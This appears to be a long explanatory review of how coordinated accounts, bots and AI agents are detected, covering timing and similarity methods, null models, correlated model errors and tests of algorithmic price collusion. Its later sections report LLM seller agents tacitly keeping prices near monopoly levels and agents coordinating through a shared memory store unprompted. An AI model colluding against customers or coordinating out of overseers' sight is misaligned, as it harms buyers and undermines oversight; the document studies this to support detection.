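SynchroTrap measures the similarity between accounts by applying the Jaccard coefficient to actions instead of members, without considering the content of their photos. It joins accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats every connected set as a candidate group.

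Requiring a shared object also makes the method fast enough for a large platform. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If those accounts are spread over 10,000 pages, with 100 acting on each, SynchroTrap has to compare fewer than 50 million pairs.

In August 2013, the system found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in samples |
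|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing an app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other detectors, where it already had them, had missed at least 70% of these accounts. The precision figures come from Facebook's security staff, who inspected random samples by hand. The staff discarded groups with fewer than about 200 accounts, so the figures apply only to large groups, and a ring of twenty fake reviewers would not have appeared in the results. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts the system missed, so there is no figure for recall.

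Cao and colleagues attribute the synchrony to costs. Operators rent or hijack machines for a limited time, and their customers want a certain number of followers or likes by a deadline. Language models have made writing cheaper, but a seller who has promised 5,000 followers by Friday still needs 5,000 accounts to follow the same person that week. Someone who wants to shift opinion over several years has no such deadline, so timing is much less likely to reveal that operation.

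An operator can also spread actions out to avoid matches. The paper shows that if the period contains *w* matching windows, at most C(*w*, ⌊*w*/2⌋) accounts could do this on one object, which is the number of ways to choose half the windows. With four windows the limit is 6. But with the 168 one-hour windows in a week, it is about 2 × 10⁴⁹, so in practice it doesn't restrict anyone. The extra time and machines an operator would need are a more realistic obstacle.

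### Who engages with whom

Bots that promote one another need to interact, however varied their posts are. On average, a fox8 bot followed 13.4 others in the botnet, and the number varied little from bot to bot. Among ordinary users, follower counts are much more uneven. Yang and Menczer also found replies between 0.2% of possible pairs of bots, compared with 0.016% of pairs among the other accounts that had posted the telltale phrase. They had not used follows or replies to select the bots, so these patterns are separate evidence that the bots were connected.

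The comparison group matters because two random Twitter accounts almost never reply to each other, so nearly any community would look suspicious beside a random sample. The accounts chosen for comparison at least shared an interest in AI, but a close-knit hobby group might still have as many internal replies as fox8 did.

Another approach looks for accounts with few ties to real users. SybilRank, which Facebook could run on its friendship graph, ranks such accounts low. When Cao and colleagues applied it to the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught installing apps, 80% were in the lowest quarter. But some of the accounts caught uploading photos ranked near the top. Operators sometimes take over existing accounts, which may have real friends and years of genuine posts. Of the app-installing accounts that Facebook's staff reviewed, about 64% had been taken over through malware or social engineering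 (tricking the owner).

A hijacked account can therefore belong to a group without its owner knowing, so SynchroTrap's operators cancelled only the actions that matched those of other accounts in the group.

### Changes in an account's behaviour

If a hijacked account starts to act differently, the change may be evidence. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, March 2026) tested this by turning each account's history into two strings of symbols. One string records actions, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. The other records the kinds of content, such as text, links, hashtags and images, but not what the text says.

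They then cut the strings into segments and measured how much each segment differed from earlier ones. Suppose an account makes three posts and one repost in one segment, then one post and three reposts in the next. If we count only these two symbols, the cosine similarity of the segments is (3×1 + 1×3)/10, or 0.6, so the distance is 0.4. An account that repeats the same mix has a distance of 0.

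Counting symbols ignores their order. The researchers therefore also used a distance based on file compression, where *C* is the compressed size of a string:

```
distance(s₁, s₂) = [ C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂)) ] / max(C(s₁), C(s₂))
```

If two segments compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and to 60 bytes together, the distance is (60 − 40)/50, or 0.4. The more patterns the segments share, the less extra space the second one takes.

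Across several datasets, most human accounts had distances between 0.1 and 0.3. Bots varied more, with some barely changing, as one would expect of a fixed script, and others changing drastically, perhaps because someone had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same influence campaign tended to change by similar amounts, so the measure is useful for finding groups.

The distributions of bots and humans overlap considerably. For actions, the fox8 bots and the human accounts both peaked between 0.1 and 0.3, so this measure alone hardly separates them. For content, humans stayed mostly in that range while the bots spread towards higher values. The study plots these distributions but doesn't calculate their overlap. A classifier that used both measures had an F1 of 0.89, which suggests that it misclassified roughly one account in nine. In two of the four influence campaigns plotted, Venezuela_4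 and Uganda_2, the coordinated accounts' actions also changed in much the same way as ordinary users' actions.

The researchers then compared their best classifiers with three standard ways of detecting coordination.

| Method | F1 on fox8 | Average F1 on 32 influence campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Same retweets | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Synchronised activity | 0.99 | 0.76 |

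Two simpler methods did better on fox8, but the dataset was an easy test for them because its human accounts come from collections made years before the botnet was active. Those accounts could hardly have retweeted the same posts as the bots or been online at the same moments. The influence campaigns are a fairer test because their comparison accounts discussed similar topics in the same periods. Behaviour change ranked first in 24 of the 32 campaigns.

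Its lead also comes partly from how it was tested. The classifier learned from every account in a campaign except the one it was judging, but an investigator facing a new campaign has no such examples. The researchers also reported the settings that gave the highest scores. Many of the comparison accounts had posted too irregularly for a week-by-week analysis, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the campaign accounts.

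All of these tests used equal numbers of coordinated and ordinary accounts. If the fox8 classifier misclassified 6% of each group and an investigator ran it on 10,000 accounts, including 100 bots, it would find 94 bots and wrongly flag 594 people. A change in behaviour can help rank accounts for closer inspection, but people's behaviour also changes when they change jobs, have children or lose interest in politics.

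### Addresses, devices and payment details

Platforms and deployers can also compare records that outsiders don't see, such as the network addresses, browser cookies and payment cards that accounts use. A match can connect accounts that have not yet done anything suspicious. *EVILCOHORT* (2015), tested on a webmail service and four social networks, identifies accounts under a botnet's control even if they have posted no malicious content.

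A shared IP address can mean very little, though. At Facebook in 2013, a few addresses each served more than 100,000 users a day, probably through large networks or shared gateways. Connected accounts may also use different addresses. The two million accounts that SynchroTrap caught had used about 1.2 million. As with links and hashtags, a rare match should count for more than a common one. For example, a shared payment card is usually better evidence than a shared university IP address.

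AI companies now use such records to link their own customers' accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using Claude for it.

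| Laboratory accused | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

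Some of this evidence connects accounts to one another, and some connects them to a controller. Shared payment methods suggest that one party paid for several accounts but may not reveal who it was. Anthropic used the metadata to name the laboratories. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Many customers try a new model on the first day, so the switch is stronger evidence when accounts already linked in other ways make it together.

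The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a business customer. Text still helped to identify the group, because a deployer can read the prompts. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The prompts behind varied social media posts may also be almost identical, but the social media platform doesn't have access to them.

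According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access through resellers' proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Grouping accounts by infrastructure would identify the reseller's network, but to find one customer's requests, an investigator would have to separate the traffic within each account.

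Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and that industry partners corroborated some of them. But it hasn't published the account records or an error rate, so outsiders can't check the grouping. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the three laboratories it accuses and defends export controls in its post. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly when the article appeared.

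### Coordinated posting on Moltbook

Every account on Moltbook is supposed to be an agent, so looking for bots there is pointless. Many of the agents may run on the same few models, which makes similar wording weaker evidence of coordination than it would be elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless identified coordinated puppet clusters on the platform.

Agents that react to the same thing can look coordinated even if they never react to each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes early activity on the site as closer to parallel reactions and posts with little engagement than to sustained conversation. If thirty agents comment on a popular post within minutes, a method based on timing and shared targets will find thirty matching actions, even though each agent may only have checked the front page on schedule.

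*Let There Be Claws* (2026) uses two graphs that help with this distinction, one showing which agents took part in the same discussions and the other showing who commented on whom. A group that is dense in the first graph and almost empty in the second looks more like a crowd than a conversation. It could still be coordinated, since a controller can send agents to the same thread without having them reply to one another. The paper examines whether such structures arise from the agents' own interactions or from central promotion and outside coordination, which public comments alone may not reveal.

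Coordination on Moltbook also seems to be brief. *MoltGraph* (2026) combines data on agents, communities, posts and comments with snapshots of what the site was displaying at the time. In its data, 98.33% of detected coordination episodes lasted less than a day, so an investigator who added up a month of activity could easily miss them. Some of these episodes may be accidental bursts of activity, but chance is a much less likely explanation when the same agents keep coming together on unrelated posts.

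Researchers can use the snapshots to examine whether coordinated engagement changed what other agents were likely to see afterwards. The case study presents this as a plausible way to steer attention. The top 1% of agents account for 29% of all engagement on the site, so a few well-placed agents could set off a large reaction among unconnected agents, which would then look like part of the group.

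Even a sudden change in one agent's behaviour is ambiguous on Moltbook. Its owner may have rewritten the instructions, another post may have influenced the agent, or someone else may have taken over the account. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

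## Telling coordination from coincidence

The methods described so far find the accounts that are most alike, but in any set of accounts some pairs will be more alike than the rest. To claim that a group is coordinating, an investigator also has to show that independent accounts would rarely look so similar.

### False links and false flags

Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. A detector that wrongly links only one in a million unconnected pairs would still produce about 50 false links. Many scientists call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. By that standard, about 2.5 million unconnected pairs would look connected.

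False links tend to bunch together. Fans of the same football club share the same URLs for the same reason, so if two of them look connected, a third probably will too. A tiny cluster is therefore weaker evidence of coordination than it would be if the 50 false links fell at random. In that case, most would join separate pairs of accounts, and the chance that they linked every pair in some group of three would be about one in six million.

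Flagging individual accounts has a similar problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are coordinated, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 accounts and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so its precision is 90/189, or 48%. Precision falls further if coordinated accounts are rarer.

| Coordinated accounts among 10,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
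|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The last row has equal numbers of coordinated and ordinary accounts, as in the tests of behaviour change.

A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With such a test and the same error rates, 81 of the coordinated accounts and only one of the others would fail both. But fans who repost the same posts probably also use the same hashtags, so two behavioural tests often make the same mistakes. A shared payment card is better as a second piece of evidence, because fans have no reason to share one.

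### Shuffling the data

A null model has to allow for how active the accounts are. Suppose accounts choose from 1,000 equally popular links. A and B each post 10 different links and share two, while C and D each post 200 and share 40. Both pairs have an unweighted cosine similarity of 0.2. If the accounts picked links at random, the chance of a pair like A and B sharing at least two would be about 0.4%, while the chance of a pair like C and D sharing at least 40 would be over 50%. Only the overlap between A and B is surprising, and even that isn't enough to act on, because if 10,000 accounts each picked 10 links at random, nearly 200,000 pairs would share two or more.

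Real links differ enormously in popularity, so researchers estimate the chance level by shuffling. Pacheco and colleagues suggested this in 2020 as future work, and Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, developed it into a full method. They start with a two-column list that has a row for each time an account used an item, such as a link or hashtag. They keep the account column fixed and shuffle the item column. Every account is then as active as before and every item as popular, but who used which item is random. They recompute the similarities and repeat this many times. If *B* is the number of repetitions and *β* is the number in which a pair is at least as similar as it really was, then:

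```
p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)
```

Reshuffling the whole list each time took too long, so Silva and colleagues approximated it by drawing 100,000 random samples for each combination of activity levels.

In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair had one above 0.9, which means that random choices would usually have made that pair even more similar. The typical similarity after shuffling was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used 10 hashtags and above 0.9 for accounts that had used 500, so no single similarity threshold could be right for both.

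With 100,000 samples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. Among 49,995,000 independent pairs, about 500 would reach it by chance. Silva and colleagues don't correct for the number of pairs, so they use their scores only to rank accounts. Their best variant multiplies a pair's p-values across reposts, hashtags and links, then multiplies the results across all of an account's partners. Its AUROC averaged about 0.75 across nine operations, but ranged from 1.0 on one Venezuelan operation to 0.34 on an Iranian one, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

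### Adding up weak links

A group can stand out even if none of its pairs does. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* turns each pair's p-value into a score, −ln(*p*) − 1, which averages 0 for independent accounts. If *k* coordinated accounts are hidden among *n*, one fast test can detect them when the average score within the group exceeds:

```
√n / (k − 1)
```

For 100 coordinated accounts among 10,000, the threshold is about 1.0, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.13 within the group. That is too weak to implicate any two accounts, but the group's 4,950 pairs together amount to strong evidence. Smaller groups need much stronger links. For a ring of 20, the threshold is about 5.3, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.002.

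These thresholds hold only approximately for groups of this size. They also assume that the scores are independent, which they are not if the accounts are fans of the same club. The researchers found unusually dense groups in almost every network. Under one null model, theory predicted that the known operation was undetectable in 51 of the networks. A search still found a group denser than expected by chance in 47 of these, but only 15 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would. A dense cluster is therefore poor evidence that an investigator has found the operation.

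### What shuffling cannot remove

Shuffling assumes that every account is equally likely to post any item, apart from differences in activity and popularity. A coffee enthusiast is then as likely to link to a football report as to an equally popular grinder review. Two enthusiasts who have never met will look more alike than the null model predicts, because it doesn't account for their shared hobby. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits topics, communities and timing.

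If an investigator shuffled only among accounts interested in coffee, and coordinated accounts had written most of the posts about a particular grinder, the shuffled data would include their behaviour and make it look normal. Any shuffle has a milder version of this problem. A hundred coordinated accounts that push the same link make it popular, so sharing it seems less suspicious.

News, like the noon price cut in the coffee grinder example, can make unconnected accounts act at the same time. To allow for this, *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* keeps each account's choice of items and randomises only the times. The paper compares four ways of doing this on 26 known operations. The last column shows the share of networks in which the operation should be easy to detect.

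| What the null model keeps | What can still look like coordination | Easy to detect |
|---|---|---|
| When all accounts together used the item | Similarity beyond a shared reaction to the item | 36% |
| Each account's active days and usual hours | Independent reactions to the same news | 54% |
| Each account's first and last action | Daily routines and reactions to news | 81% |
| The period in which anyone took that kind of action | Nearly every pattern in time | 84% |

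The first null model treats some real coordination as chance. If only two accounts in the data posted a link, the link's whole history consists of their posts, so their timing can't look unusual. Tests against the last two null models recovered the known operations best but also found synchrony among ordinary users. None of the four models controls for both an account's routine and an item's popularity over time. An investigator who reports that a group is "significant" should therefore name the null model used.

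Activists in a genuine campaign who agree to post at noon are coordinating, so a null model that flags them has not produced a false positive. But Malkamäki and colleagues point out that civil society groups may also draw attention to an issue at the same moment without any agreement. Their posts could look the same in either case, and shuffling would not reveal whether they had planned the timing.

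### Did states coordinate their operations?

An alternative to shuffling is to compare suspect accounts with real accounts that discussed the same subjects. This comparison overturned a prominent claim about influence operations on Twitter.

In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to states. They counted retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts linked to different states, and reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states. Their two case studies were Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran.

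The analysis assumed that any interaction between two listed accounts was coordinated, so it could not identify coincidental ones. Cuban accounts directed 6,649 interactions at other states' accounts, in a dataset with 4.8 million Cuban tweets. To judge whether that is a lot, we would need to know how often ordinary users interacted with the same accounts or with one another across the same borders.

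Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, supplied a comparison. They used 26 campaigns from 16 countries, along with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. For retweets, they gave each account a score for its interest in another state:

```
score = (retweets of that state's accounts / all retweets by the account)
        × (retweets of that state's accounts / original posts by that state's accounts)
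```

Suppose the other state's accounts wrote 1,000 posts and an account retweeted five of them. If it made only 50 retweets, its score is 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.0005. If it made 5,000, its score is a hundred times lower. This adjusts for very active accounts, which occasionally retweet almost anyone. The researchers scored replies in the same way. They also measured five kinds of similarity between accounts from different states, such as using the same hashtags or reposting the same posts.

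They then used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks both groups' scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. If states were coordinating, accounts in their operations should have ranked above ordinary users.

None of the 197 tests was significant. The operations' accounts ranked higher in only nine, and the lowest p-value among these was 0.39, for Armenian and Russian accounts that retweeted the same posts. Qatar and the joint Egypt-UAE operation had seemed connected when the researchers added up interactions by state, but their p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. Neither of Wang and colleagues' case studies was among the nine.

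So Pantè and colleagues found no support for any of the claims they could test. Six of the original thirteen states (Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Uganda) were missing from their data, so the claims about them remain untested. The test also compares whole groups of accounts, so a few accounts liaising with another state might not have changed the ranking much. The researchers chose the ordinary users by their hashtags, and they acknowledge that this may have made the comparison group too broad or too narrow. The study shows that the evidence for coordination was inadequate, but it doesn't rule out that some states coordinated.

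### Agents built on the same model

Agents that run on the same model can match without any contact, and even different models often give the same answers.

Agreement on wrong answers is more informative than agreement on right ones, since two good models will naturally agree when both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, which had 71 models, and 42% of the time on the other, which had 349. Random guesses would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

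Two papers from 2026 report similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

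Random guessing is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, just as some links are more popular. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses all the other models' answers to the same questions to estimate how often two models should agree. If most models give the same wrong answer, a match between two of them is only weak evidence that they are more alike than the rest.

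The same dispute has arisen over open-ended writing. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity of one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the same family produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

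Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is far too low, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. They instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

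It is more useful for an investigator to know how common a particular answer is. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. If twenty unconnected agents received this request, about sixteen would probably mention a river. Only 2.7% of answers mentioned a calligrapher, so it would be more suspicious if several agents did, unless they all ran on a model that often gives that answer.

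Copies of the same model don't always behave alike, though. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), models played a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is with a light. The other player has to guess the animal, and the two can't agree on a code beforehand. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it could play successfully with itself. Other models weren't consistent, and they did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. An investigator therefore can't assume that two agents would have matched anyway just because they share a model, and has to measure this for the task in question.

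### Running isolated copies

An investigator can estimate how often bots would behave alike without coordinating by giving fresh copies of the model the same task, with no contact between them, and counting how often they produce the suspicious behaviour. Suppose twenty shopping agents all recommend the same coffee grinder. If 95% of isolated copies also choose it, twenty unconnected agents would all choose it about 36% of the time. If only 60% of isolated copies choose it, that would happen about 0.004% of the time.

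Testing a rare phrase requires more isolated copies. If 200 of them never produce a phrase that several of the agents used, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, there is a 3.6% chance that at least two of twenty unconnected agents would use it, and a 0.3% chance that at least three would. These figures assume that the investigator chose the phrase beforehand. Someone who searches thousands of phrases for a match will usually find one. A phrase that seems distinctive to a person may also be common for the model, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name.

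The isolated copies need the same model version, instructions and tools as the suspects, and access to the public information available at the time. A copy that never saw the noon price cut might recommend another grinder, which would make the suspects look coordinated when they weren't. The deployer can usually recreate these conditions if it kept the records and still has the model, but an outsider often doesn't know which model the agents used.

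Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran a particularly clean version of this control in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Two agents each had half of an arithmetic problem and needed the other's result. Both could save notes in a store, but nobody told them that the store was shared or that other agents existed. In two independently built versions, both agents found the correct answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs, respectively. When each agent had a private but otherwise identical store, they succeeded in none. The model, instructions and tools were the same, so only access to the other agent's notes can explain the difference.

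The experiment also produced a false sign of contact. In one run, two other agents with unrelated problems each saved their result under the obvious name "eighth_term", and the second result overwrote the first. When the first agent opened the entry, it found the other's number, rejected it as incorrect, and submitted its own answer. The log showed one agent reading another's note, although the two had only happened to choose the same name.

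If isolated copies behave just like the suspects, contact isn't needed to explain the match, but it may still have occurred.

### Takedown lists as an answer key

To find out how often a detector is right, researchers need to test it on groups of accounts already known to be coordinated. Most use lists of accounts that a platform has removed and attributed to an operation, but these lists leave out any accounts the platform missed.

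Suppose an operation has 200 accounts and the platform caught 100. A detector flags 140 accounts: 90 that the platform caught, 40 that it missed and 10 that belong to ordinary users.

| Measure | Judged by the list | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90/140 = 64% | 130/140 = 93% |
| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 130/200 = 65% |

Measured against the list, the detector appears to accuse more innocent accounts and miss fewer members than it really does. Tuning it to score well on the list would train it to ignore the 40 accounts that the platform missed, which may be the best hidden.

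There is some evidence that lists of known operations are biased toward accounts that are easier to catch. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, the null models that ignore daily routines recovered known operations best. This suggests that the listed accounts made little effort to imitate the timing of ordinary users, perhaps because the platform missed those that did.

The choice of ordinary users may also explain part of this result. As in Luceri and colleagues' study, researchers had at most 100 posts from each ordinary user. These all came from the dates of the operation, while the listed accounts' posts often covered much longer periods. If two accounts each post a link at a random time within ten days, they are about a hundred times more likely to post it in the same hour than if the period were a thousand days. Posts equally close in time therefore look much more suspicious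 when they come from listed accounts.

Filtering out inactive accounts can also change the test. Silva and colleagues could score only 124 of the 699 listed accounts in one Chinese operation, so their result doesn't cover the other 575. In their UAE dataset, listed accounts made up 26% of the total before filtering and 86% afterwards, so a detector that picked accounts at random from the filtered data would have had a precision of about 86%.

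The lists also don't show which accounts worked together. An operation may contain several teams that never had any contact, and a detector that correctly separates them scores no higher for it. Checking flagged accounts by hand, as Pacheco and colleagues did, gives an estimate of precision but can't reveal the members a detector missed. Researchers can avoid both problems by adding a simulated group to real data, since they then know every member and every link. As with simulated swarms, though, a detector that finds this group may still miss real ones.

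## Detecting cooperation that needs no messages

Most research on tacit coordination concerns pricing algorithms, because sellers can usually see each other's prices and customers lose if prices stay high. An investigator has to work out from the sellers' behaviour alone whether their prices depend on one another.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two shops sell similar packs of coffee filters, which cost them $1 each. If both care only about today's profit, they will charge about $1.47, the competitive price, because neither can then gain by changing its price alone. If one owner ran both shops, the most profitable price would be about $1.92, the monopoly price. The table gives each shop's profit per potential customer.

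| Prices | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $0.22 | $0.22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $0.34 | $0.34 |
| The first cuts to $1.66, the second stays at $1.92 | $0.41 | $0.20 |

Starting from $1.92, the first shop can gain 7 cents by cutting its price for a day. But if the second shop responds and both charge $1.47 the next day, the first shop loses 12 cents. A shop that expects this response does better by not cutting its price. The shops don't have to agree on anything, as long as each has learned that the other will respond to a price cut.

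### The profit index

Researchers usually measure how far sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly with a profit index:

```
index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)
```

If the shops earn $0.30, the index is (0.30 − 0.22)/(0.34 − 0.22), or 0.67. An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit.

A high index doesn't prove coordination, because sellers can also end up with high prices by mistake. A shop that raises its price from $1.47 to $1.92 loses about 73% of its sales if it does so alone, but only about 22% if its competitor makes the same change at the same time. After a joint increase, a program that tracks only its own sales might estimate that customers barely respond to price, and keep its price high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that this can happen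 with simple programs that estimate demand and then choose the price that looks best. The programs experiment independently and never threaten or punish each other, but their prices still become correlated.

### Forcing a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) presented the founding simulation, which used the market in the example above. The sellers ran on Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, then corrects that estimate based on the result. It also tries random prices, often at first and less over time.

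The situation was the pair of prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, each program had 225 situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and generally let each one continue until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took between 400,000 and several million periods.

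The average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across learning settings. In the main experiment, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period, then let both programs resume their learned strategies. When both had settled at $1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly $1.54. Prices mostly returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut made the first program worse off in the long run.

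After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before returning to the original level. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as a punishment, and that a system drifting back to its resting point would not produce it. They also found that programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. But *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reviews work in which memoryless programs reach high prices through "spurious" collusion, for example because they experiment too little.

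### Does punishment keep the price high?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, replicated the simulation and found the same pattern of price cuts and recovery. They then tested the programs with learning switched off and concluded that the pattern doesn't show why prices are high. The return to high prices has more than one possible cause, and it depends on the two programs having trained together. They argue that prices stay high because the programs never try to undercut, rather than because undercutting would be unprofitable.

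Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, had calculated that the best possible response to the rival's final strategy would have raised a program's profit by at most 1.2% on average, whatever the learning settings.

An investigator who only wants to know whether two bots are coordinating may not need to establish whether one bot's response deters the other. If one bot reliably changes its price because the other did, its actions depend on the other's, even if the response is too weak to deter anyone. Deterrence matters for explaining why the price is high and for predicting what would bring it down.

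The test can also miss sellers whose high prices don't rely on punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can, with some probability, settle indefinitely on high prices without a reward-and-punishment strategy. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that further tests supported a finding of tacit collusion in some high-profit simulations but not necessarily in others.

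### Language-model sellers

Q-learning needs so many periods of training that it would be practical for few real sellers, whereas language models are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. It was told to maximise long-run profit, but not that its competitor was an AI.

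The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other reminded them that undercutting the competitor typically increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. In February 2026 they retested the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average profit corresponded to an index of about 0.43, so the effect was weaker but still present.

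The agents' plans suggest a reason. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered them by about as much.

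Evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the first prompt, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next period. With the second prompt, the difference was only about 0.2 cents. These figures come from ordinary play, without forced price cuts, so they don't establish how an agent would respond to a sudden deviation.

Forced price cuts are harder to interpret when the agents are language models, because the same prompt can produce different answers. An agent that lowers its price after a rival's cut might have done so anyway. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) deals with this by copying the whole market, including the agents' histories, their notes and all future random draws. In one copy, an agent is made to cut its price by, say, 10% for one period, and in the other it isn't. Any difference between the copies is then due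 to the cut. The audit also includes agents that are known to punish price cuts, because if the test misses those, finding no punishment by other agents isn't evidence that they don't punish.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and four models, using each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. More sellers make undercutting more tempting. The competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. A seller that cuts from the monopoly price to $1.50 raises its profit from $0.20 to $0.34 if the others don't respond. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the table covers the last 50 periods of some of them.

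| Sellers | Average index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers had a negative index even though their prices were the highest. They charged so much that many customers bought nothing, which hurt the sellers as well as the customers. A low index therefore doesn't prove competition either.

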